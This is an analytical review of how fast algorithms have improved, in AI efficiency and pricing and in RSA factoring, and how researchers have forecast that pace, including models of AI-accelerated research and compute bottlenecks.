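Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a test. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the test. For each test they then fitted

ln(cost) = constant + a × ln(y/(1 − y)) + b × time

where y is the score as a fraction and b is the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

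To estimate how much of the fall in price came from competition, they repeated the fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Finally, they removed the effect of cheaper chips. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and for a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition.

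| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Difference, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The 90% intervals for the remainder are 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. The hardware adjustment assumes that chip costs fall 30% a year, but the source that Gundlach and colleagues cite gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar instead, which would leave a remainder of about 3.5.

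The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than better chips alone would produce. They suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or abilities these tests don't measure. The factor of 3 therefore describes the models that are cheapest for their score rather than the typical model.

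### Why cheaper answers may not mean cheaper training

The remainder in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate includes better training data and distillation as well as new model designs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the threefold figure for running costs but proposes distillation as the main explanation. As the largest models improve, small models distilled from them reach scores that previously required a large model. Since computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, a model a tenth of the size costs about a tenth as much to run.

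If Byrnes is right, the price can fall threefold a year without a similar fall in the compute needed to train a leading model. Developers can also cut running costs, and so the price, by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, but this raises the training compute.

Byrnes did not measure how much distillation contributed, and the price data are consistent with his explanation but do not confirm it. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that greater use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs in more capable models could explain the difference. But sellers may also charge a high margin for a new capability until competitors match it, which would produce the same pattern.

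Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computation, achieving that score costs 10 times as much as the previous record. When the cost of running the test was held constant, GPQA scores improved about half as fast as they did without that limit.

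### Price per token and price per task

Estimates based on the price per token are often much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford report which found that the price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites an Epoch AI study that found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score a model had to reach.

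Price per token can be misleading because newer models often generate more tokens. If a new model costs a third as much per token but generates 12 times as many, the task costs four times as much. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They also studied a later period and included many more models.

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which does count tokens. They looked for the cheapest model that reached each score on five tests of mathematics, science and game skills. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain GPQA score at $0.30 a question, and less than 18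 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004.

Costs fell faster for newer capabilities, by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a score was first reached and by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that a seller can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, the early rate is a poor measure of algorithmic progress. Price competition was strong in 2026, when PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks.

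Zhu studied the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each score. He placed models on a capability scale and estimated how the listed price per token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The average listed price rose 7% a year, so the whole decline came from newer models offering more capability at similar prices. Half of the total change came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

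Zhu's result also depends on the capability scale. When he removed six tests that showed signs of leaking into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998). But one common correction for measurement error reduced the estimated yearly fall in prices from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold. The price index depends on the distances between models, which the ranking doesn't determine. Any estimate of algorithmic progress that uses a capability scale also depends on these distances, including the 6-fold a year from Ho, Denain and colleagues.

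The first version of Zhu's paper also reported a result per completed task, but the current version withdraws it. Three ways of calculating the yearly change give a 36% rise, a 120% rise and a 38% fall, and none of these changes is statistically significant. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs, so they cannot confirm or contradict the 13-fold figure.

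### Techniques applied after training

Most estimates of training efficiency leave out gains from post-training. In an early attempt to measure these gains, Davidson and colleagues (2023) used published results to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of more than a dozen techniques. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20-fold.

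| Technique | Gain | Extra training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought (asking a model to reason step by step) | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Rating 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

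Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. These figures can't be multiplied together to get a total, because many apply only to one kind of task and Davidson and colleagues did not know how well the techniques would combine. The gains also depend on model size. Chain of thought, for instance, usually helps large models more.

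### The step to reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of earlier GPT models, then used it to find the compute corresponding to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute, although the reasoning training had probably added less than 20%.

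Other tests and model pairs gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The uncertainty comes partly from guesses about which models share pre-training. Ho and Berg assume, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. They think the step to reasoning models was plausibly larger than the step to the Transformer. That is reasonable if the Transformer's gain was about 7, as one statistical fit found, but not if it was several hundred, as the extrapolated experiments suggest.

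The gain was also uneven. About 10% of the tests Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning seemed to help little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning helps most in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers during training.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so the gain can be roughly divided between training and longer reasoning. Each contributed about half on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would consist of two factors of about 3.2. But the first factor is not purely a training gain, because even without extended reasoning the model wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended reasoning increased its output a further 10 to 20 times.

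### Computation at the time of use

A tenfold saving in training compute therefore comes with more compute for every answer. Suppose a reasoning model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to answer a question. An ordinary model that matches it needs ten times the training compute. By the Chinchilla rule, the ordinary model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, but it writes far fewer tokens, so an answer takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The table shows the total compute for training and use.

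| Questions answered | Ordinary model (FLOP) | Reasoning model (FLOP) | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 |
| 10 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 |

With these invented numbers, the same method cuts computation by 90% for a developer who answers a million questions but more than doubles it for one who answers 10 billion. Users can also change the limit on reasoning, which affects both the score and the computation used. A single speedup factor is therefore meaningful only for a stated amount of reasoning and number of uses.

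Algorithmic progress has no finite speedup factor for tasks that a model previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more reinforcement learning can enable a model to do such tasks. The essay also says that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, but that there is little data on how its results scale.

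### Amodei's compute multipliers

Developers know their own methods and training compute, so their estimates could fill some of these gaps. The best-known is Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year, which he explains in a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei calls an improvement that halves the cost of a result a "compute multiplier" of 2. In his example, it lets a developer reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He says leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Two multipliers of 2, or about eight of 1.2, would give a factor of 4 if the gains multiply fully.

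It is unclear what Amodei's figure of 4 a year includes. Just before giving it, he says that his team's earlier figure of 1.68 a year leaves out efficiency and hardware. If the new figure includes better chips, dividing it by Epoch AI's hardware trend of 1.49 a year gives 2.7, the same as the main statistical estimate for pre-training.

Byrnes finds the figure implausible because 4-fold a year for seven years would be a gain of about 16,000-fold. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and problems with the connections between them cut utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that training uses, from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Useful computation has only doubled, but anyone who counts the restored utilization as a separate 1.5-fold "algorithmic" gain will calculate a 3-fold increase.

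Byrnes's other example is low-precision arithmetic on new chips, a saving that an outside analyst would already have counted under hardware. He adds that utilization gains can't continue indefinitely, because a company that starts at 40% can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.

One reply is that both gains are real for the company. Without its engineers' work, the company in the first example would have a third less useful computation. The error arises only if someone multiplies Amodei's figure by a separate estimate of growth in chips or in their peak performance. Amodei may also be counting better data and distillation, as Byrnes acknowledges, or methods for handling long texts. Byrnes doubts that long-text methods could account for a factor of 100 but cannot rule it out.

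Another reply is that Amodei's figure applies only to recent progress. He wrote that the rate had probably "sped up significantly" since 2020. If it was 1.68 times a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 times a year by 2025, the total gain over seven years would be about 330-fold, not 16,000-fold. Byrnes finds this reading too generous and thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold. But the quoted passage does not give a seven-year total, and a 330-fold gain is much easier to reconcile with the other evidence, especially if it includes gains from data.

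Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. Amodei has seen results that outsiders have not, but a developer's guess is hard to use without knowing what it includes. Amodei's figure of 4, the price-based figure of 3 and the statistical estimate of about 3 roughly agree, but this only weakly supports any of them, because the price-based figure concerns the cost of running models and the other two concern training.

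## Past forecasts checked against what happened

A measured rate of progress is useful for planning only if it continues. Cryptographers have been testing such forecasts longer than anyone else, because encrypted messages may have to stay secret for decades. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, each user publishes a number n that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor n can read the user's messages. A longer n is safer but slows encryption, so to choose its length, cryptographers have to forecast how fast factoring will improve.

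### From the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve

In 1977 *Scientific American* published a 129-digit number as a factoring challenge from the inventors of RSA. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored the published number between September 1993 and April 1994, sharing the work over the internet.

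Faster computers explain little of this error. At a billion steps a second, 40 quadrillion years is about 10³³ steps. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, put the actual work at no more than 5,000 Mips-years. One Mips-year is a year of computing at about a million instructions a second, so this is at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions. Later progress accounts for only part of the difference, because the continued fraction method, a forerunner of the one the volunteers used, already existed in 1977 and would have needed far fewer than 10³³ steps.

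The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which factors a number n by looking for two squares that differ by a multiple of n. If n is 1,649, then 41² = n + 32 and 43² = n + 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The squares of 41 × 43 and 80 therefore differ by a multiple of n. The greatest common divisor of 41 × 43 − 80 and n is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

This works because 32 and 200 have only the small prime factors 2 and 5. For a large n, a program collects many numbers that have only small prime factors, then works out which ones to multiply so that every prime appears an even number of times, which makes the product a square.

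The quadratic sieve factors a number n by searching for numbers that have only small prime factors. The candidates are about half as long as n, and few numbers of that length qualify. The number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988, uses an extended number system in which the candidates are much shorter. Each success requires two candidates with only small prime factors at once, but short numbers are so much more likely to qualify that the method is faster when n is large.

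Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, a handbook chapter from 2004, describes the running times of both methods with one formula:

L[n, r, α] = exp(α (ln n)ʳ (ln ln n)¹⁻ʳ)

If r is 1, the time grows exponentially with the number of digits. If r is 0, it grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. The quadratic sieve has r = 1/2 and α = 1, and the number field sieve has r = 1/3 and α = 1.923. The table applies the formula to numbers of different lengths.

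| Digits in n | Steps, quadratic sieve | Steps, number field sieve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.3 |
| 129 | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 |
| 155 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4 |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 270 |
| 617 (2,048 bits) | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.5 × 10³⁵ | 800 million |

The formula leaves out factors that matter at practical sizes, so it gives only an approximate point where the two methods cross. That estimate does fit the records, since the team that factored a 155-digit number in 1999 used the number field sieve. The gain from the number field sieve grows with scale, as does the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Before 1988, so many different methods had arrived at r = 1/2 that some researchers suspected it was the limit. According to Lenstra, some at first believed that the number field sieve had only theoretical value.

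### Key lengths based on a forecast

In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul published recommended key lengths for every year up to 2050. They assumed that better algorithms would halve the effort of breaking a given RSA key every 18 months, and that the computing power a dollar buys would double in the same time. They argued that algorithms had contributed about as much to factoring as hardware had over the previous 25 years. They listed more than a dozen algorithmic improvements since the early 1970s and saw no reason for them to stop. Starting the calculation from a factoring record set in 1988 or 1994, instead of the one from 1999, hardly changed the recommended lengths. In slides from 1999, also titled *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra described the 18-month assumption as "so far quite accurate" and noted that Andrew Odlyzko used it too.

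Lenstra and Verheul recommend keys of at least 1,881 bits for 2020. Their formula would have given about 1,380 bits if they had expected faster computers and larger budgets but no better algorithms.

Later factoring records can be used to test the rate. The 1999 record, a 512-bit number, took at most 20 years of computing on a 450 MHz processor, or 9 years at 1 GHz. The running-time formula for the number field sieve predicts how much more computing a longer number should take if methods stay the same. If a record took less than that, the difference is progress. Lenstra reports how much computing the 576-bit record of December 2003 took. The 829-bit record of February 2020 took roughly 2,700 years on a single 2.1 GHz processor core.

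| Record | Expected cost with 1999 methods (years at 1 GHz) | Actual cost (years at 1 GHz) | Gain since 1999 | Gain if effort halves every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits, 1999 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 576 bits, 2003 | 98 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 829 bits, 2020 | 340,000 | 5,700 | 59 | 13,000 |

The forecast was almost exact after four years but about 220 times too high after twenty. Between 2003 and 2020 the effort fell only about 7-fold, or 1.13-fold a year. Even this probably overstates algorithmic progress, because a modern processor does more work per clock cycle than one from 2003. Lenstra and Verheul also warn that the formula overstates the effort for numbers much longer than the starting point.

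Some algorithmic progress continued. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports that factoring a 795-bit number took significantly less computation than earlier records had suggested, thanks to variants of the algorithm and well-chosen settings. Grace found in 2013 that the largest number anyone had factored had been growing by about 5.5 digits a year, but this simpler trend also failed to hold. From a record of 232 digits in 2009, it would have led to about 288 digits by early 2020, and the actual record was 250. One likely reason is that no new method has replaced the number field sieve on ordinary computers. Interest may also have fallen after the RSA company's factoring contest ended in 2007.

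In 2004 Lenstra combined the hardware and algorithmic rates into a "Double Moore factoring law", under which the cost of factoring a given number halves every nine months. He measured cost in dollar-days, the price of a machine multiplied by the number of days it runs, and estimated that factoring a 1,024-bit number would take at most 400 million dollar-days. Under the law, this would have fallen to about 150 dollar-days by 2020, so a $1,000 machine could have done the job in under four hours. But the 829-bit record took thousands of years of processor time. This failure is weaker evidence about algorithms than the table is, because Lenstra's starting figure came from a proposed special-purpose machine and half of the assumed fall came from hardware.

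The forecasts succeeded as security advice. The public factoring record did not pass 810 bits, the key length Lenstra and Verheul recommended for 1996, until 2020. They warned that unpublished work might be years ahead of the public records. They also deliberately underestimated the effort an attacker would need, because exposing secrets with too short a key is worse than slowing encryption with too long a one. That bias would be a flaw in a forecast of the most likely date.

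### The quantum computer needed to break RSA

Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their forecast because it was unclear whether anyone could build them. Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their length. No existing quantum computer is large enough to break the keys in use this way, so researchers estimate how many qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, one would need. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so the machine has to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

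In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's 2025 paper, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the qubit estimate to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. He kept the earlier hardware assumptions, including a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbors and a rate of one error per thousand operations.

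The largest change was in the algorithm. The 2019 design needed slightly more than 3n logical qubits for an n-bit number, or over 6,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Before 2024, no one knew how to use fewer than 1.5n. Three researchers then combined two existing results, one of them from 2017, to reduce the requirement to slightly more than n/2, or about 1,000. But their method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney removed most of this extra work and used newer forms of error correction that need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit.

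How fast this progress is depends on whether it is measured in qubits or qubit-hours. The number of qubits needed fell at least 20-fold in six years, or about 1.65-fold a year. But 20 million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. Gidney's million qubits and one week are upper limits, so the true total is somewhat lower, but most of the improvement comes from using a smaller machine for longer. That is still valuable, because building the machine is the main obstacle.

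Estimates from 2026 go lower still but assume different hardware. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, divide the work among linked modules that use atoms as qubits. They calculate that with half a million qubits and 100,000 entangled pairs a second to connect the modules, factoring would take 16% longer than on a single large machine. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses a design called Pinnacle, which would need fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits and nearly a month. Each qubit in that design connects to ten others, which may make it hard to build with low error rates, and researchers have not yet simulated its error-correcting codes extensively. The drop from a million qubits to 100,000 therefore depends partly on more demanding hardware and is not a tenfold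 algorithmic gain.

### Cotra's forecast for AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She then estimated that this requirement would halve about every two and a half years, which means falling by a factor of 1.32 each year.

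Cotra deliberately forecast slower progress than the measurements she started from. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months, and she also used a summary of Grace's results. She gave two reasons for expecting slower progress. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on those narrow, well-defined tasks, whereas no one had trained a transformative model, so the computation needed to train one could fall only as a by-product of other work. Halving that computation might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement control. She acknowledged that the size of the adjustment was largely a matter of judgment.

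Cotra also set a ceiling on the total gain from algorithms, and that ceiling depended on how much compute she assumed such a model would need. A ceiling matters more when progress is fast. Gains of 1.32-fold a year would take nearly 17 years to reach a 100-fold ceiling, while gains of 3-fold a year would take just over four.

More recent forecasts assume much faster progress. According to Epoch AI, analyses of whether AI could rapidly improve itself have generally used a rate of 3-fold a year for software progress, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have argued that this is too low. If a model needs 1,000 times more compute than anyone can afford and physical compute stays constant, better methods would close the gap in about 25 years at Cotra's rate, just over six years at 3-fold a year, and three years at Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year.

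In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her reasons was that AI systems might speed up research before then. If they did, the halving time would stay constant only in the early years.

### Extrapolating the image-recognition rate

Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.68-fold a year, measured from 2012 to 2019, can serve as a forecast for the following six years. The table compares it with Cotra's assumption and with later estimates, each extended over six years.

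| Source | Yearly factor | Gain over six years | What the gain refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.32 | 5 | Training a transformative model |
| Hernandez and Brown, extrapolated | 1.68 | 22 | Image recognition, fixed data |
| Patel and Han, model recipes | 1.24 | 3.7 | Language test scores, fixed data |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 1.57 | 15 | Language test scores |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 | 17 | Language model loss, fixed data |
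| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7 | 390 | Language model loss |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1 million | General capability, including post-training |

The extrapolation did well compared with the speedrun. It predicted a 22-fold gain, and Gundlach's rate gives 17-fold. The extrapolation was far too low compared with the statistical estimates. None of these comparisons is a proper test, because the extrapolation was for recognizing photographs and the later figures are for predicting text or answering questions. A proper test would measure the compute needed to reach the same image-recognition accuracy with 2025 methods, but researchers largely stopped submitting such records after 2019.

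The choice of measurement also matters more than any change in the rate over time. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated progress in image recognition at 2.5-fold a year, which compounds to about 600-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown measured 44-fold over the same years. Comparing the older figure for 2019 with the newer method's figure for 2022 would show a large acceleration even if the true rate had never changed.

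Cotra's rate of 1.32 is close to Patel and Han's 1.24 for model recipes alone. She may therefore have been roughly right about algorithms in the narrow sense but still have underestimated overall progress, because better training data also reduces the compute a developer needs. However, no one has identified an existing model as the kind her figure refers to, so later results for easier tasks can suggest that the figure is too low but cannot refute it.

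### Smooth averages and single breakthroughs

Lenstra found that frequent small improvements in factoring and occasional larger ones together formed a smooth trend, but warned that the trend did not rule out a surprising breakthrough. The sum of many small improvements is easier to forecast than any one of them, since an unusually good year tends to offset a bad one. This helps explain why the 18-month rate worked from 1999 to 2003. This offsetting does not protect a twenty-year forecast, because the supply of improvements can shrink over that time.

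A new method is harder to forecast than its consequences. Before 1988, the steady refinement of the quadratic sieve did not suggest that the number field sieve was coming. By the early 1990s, the new method's running-time formula implied that its advantage would grow as people factored longer numbers, so part of the next decade's progress was foreseeable. Similarly, the record of Go programs before AlphaGo did not help predict the jump in 2016.

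Some breakthroughs are too sudden for a steady rate of progress to represent. In the 1980s, a new type of attack suddenly broke a popular family of encryption systems based on the knapsack problem. Lenstra and Verheul considered this possibility for elliptic-curve encryption, against which no one had found a much better general attack since 1978. They gave two sets of key lengths, one assuming no algorithmic progress and one assuming progress as fast as for RSA. For 2020, these were 161 and 188 bits. But they feared that any real advance against elliptic curves would break the encryption outright rather than weaken it gradually.

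Even on the more cautious assumption, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would be long enough to stay secure until 2044. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a quantum computer with half a million physical qubits could break such a key.

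## What sets the pace of algorithmic progress

A trend in algorithmic progress continues only as long as its causes do. Progress in factoring, for example, slowed after 2003, when no new method replaced the number field sieve. AI research effort is still growing fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that research staff at leading AI developers have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year. Ten more years of such growth would multiply the workforce more than 5,000-fold, so hiring cannot continue at this rate for long. The future pace of progress depends on what happens when hiring slows, or when AI systems start to do the research themselves.

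### Returns to research effort

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They find that in many industries the number of researchers is rising while their productivity is falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

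Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply a standard equation for this process to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is efficiency, I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. If there is no duplication, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency r times in the long run, which is a 1.6-fold improvement if r is 0.7 and a 2.6-fold improvement if r is 1.4.

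While effort grows at a steady exponential rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. On Tadepalli's figures, in logarithms, r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Suppose developers with this r had been halving the compute needed for a fixed result every 9 months, then stopped hiring, and their researchers never duplicated each other's work. The next halving would take about 13 months, the one after that 24 months and the third 46 months, because each needs 1.9 times as much research as the one before.

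### When AI supplies the effort

If AI systems do the research, making them more efficient increases the research effort, because developers can run more copies on the same chips. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, effort is proportional to efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7, times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has only doubled in the meantime, so the work takes 2.7/2, or 1.35, times as long. With r = 1.4, each doubling takes only 1.64 times as much research, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.82 times the time.

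| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if r = 0.7 | Months needed if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 9.8 |
| Third | 22 | 8.1 |
| Fourth | 29 | 6.6 |
| Fifth | 39 | 5.4 |

At exactly r = 1, every doubling takes a year. With r = 0.7, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes more than 14 years. With r = 1.4, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency after about five and a half years. That is impossible because any task needs some computation, so the equation must fail before then, but we can't use it to work out when.

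### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the productivity of the whole US economy and for the chess engine Stockfish. Tadepalli compares the chess result with later estimates for AI by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column shows how much doubling cumulative effort would change efficiency if there were no duplication.

| Field | Source | r | Range | Gain from doubling effort |
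|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.8 |
| Image recognition | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 2.4 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.7 |

Research appears to yield much higher returns in software than in the economy as a whole, but all the ranges for software except the last include 1. The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. For example, the standard error of 0.06 for US productivity assumes that more research speeds up progress at all. Erdil and colleagues could not confirm this from the data at the 5% significance level, so the assumption has to rest on other grounds. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly steadily from 1948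 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

The estimate of r also depends on who counts as a researcher. Erdil and colleagues point out that the input for chess could be the few people who work on leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. A narrow group in a new field usually grows faster because it starts small, and dividing by faster growth gives a lower r. For AI, Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise his r from 1.07 to 4.4. If experiment compute also counts as an input, his preferred growth rate of effort rises from 0.86 to 1.15 and r falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

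The estimate of r depends just as much on how efficiency is measured. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues assume that doubling the computing budget adds 99 Elo points. Using the chess programmers' rule of 70 points instead would raise r from 0.83 to about 1.2, although 99 is probably the better choice for ratings from Stockfish's own tests. For AI, if staff grow 2.4-fold a year, r exceeds 1 only if efficiency grows faster than that. The main statistical estimate for pre-training, 2.7-fold a year, gives an r of 1.15. Gundlach's 1.6-fold from the NanoGPT speedrun gives 0.55, and Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold gives 2.7. These comparisons are rough because the efficiency estimates and the staff figures cover different years, a mismatch that Tadepalli acknowledges in his own calculation, but they show that the disagreement over past progress carries over in full to forecasts of acceleration.

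### Experiments as a bottleneck

The number of people working on AI has grown alongside the compute available for their experiments, so past progress may have come as much from the compute as from the people. If researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute, adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips will do little to speed up progress.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labor and compute can replace each other. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which developers shift the mix of the two when their relative price changes by 1%. A value above 1 means the inputs replace each other easily, and 0 means developers need them in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable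 from 0, when they counted how many experiments at the scale of leading models the compute could support. The second measure grows more slowly because each such experiment needs more compute as leading models grow. Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

A common formula shows what is at stake. Let K be compute and L research labor, both measured relative to today, and let

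speed of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is negative if the two are poor substitutes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, and finds that even unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. The equal weights used here give almost the same limit. Ten times as many researchers make research 2.8 times faster, a million times as many make it 24 times faster, and no number can make it more than 32 times faster. Once research reaches such a limit, progress slows again as ideas get harder to find. But the limit itself is very sensitive to ρ. It is only 2-fold if ρ is −1 and about a million-fold if ρ is −0.05.

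Researchers disagree about how much small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with them, reports that AI would probably help most with small experiments, where most of the work is writing the code. In some cases, however, only a large experiment can show that a new algorithm works. Waiting for results also slows progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where a training run takes under two minutes, one contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For leading AI developers, by contrast, compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, according to an estimate cited by Tadepalli.

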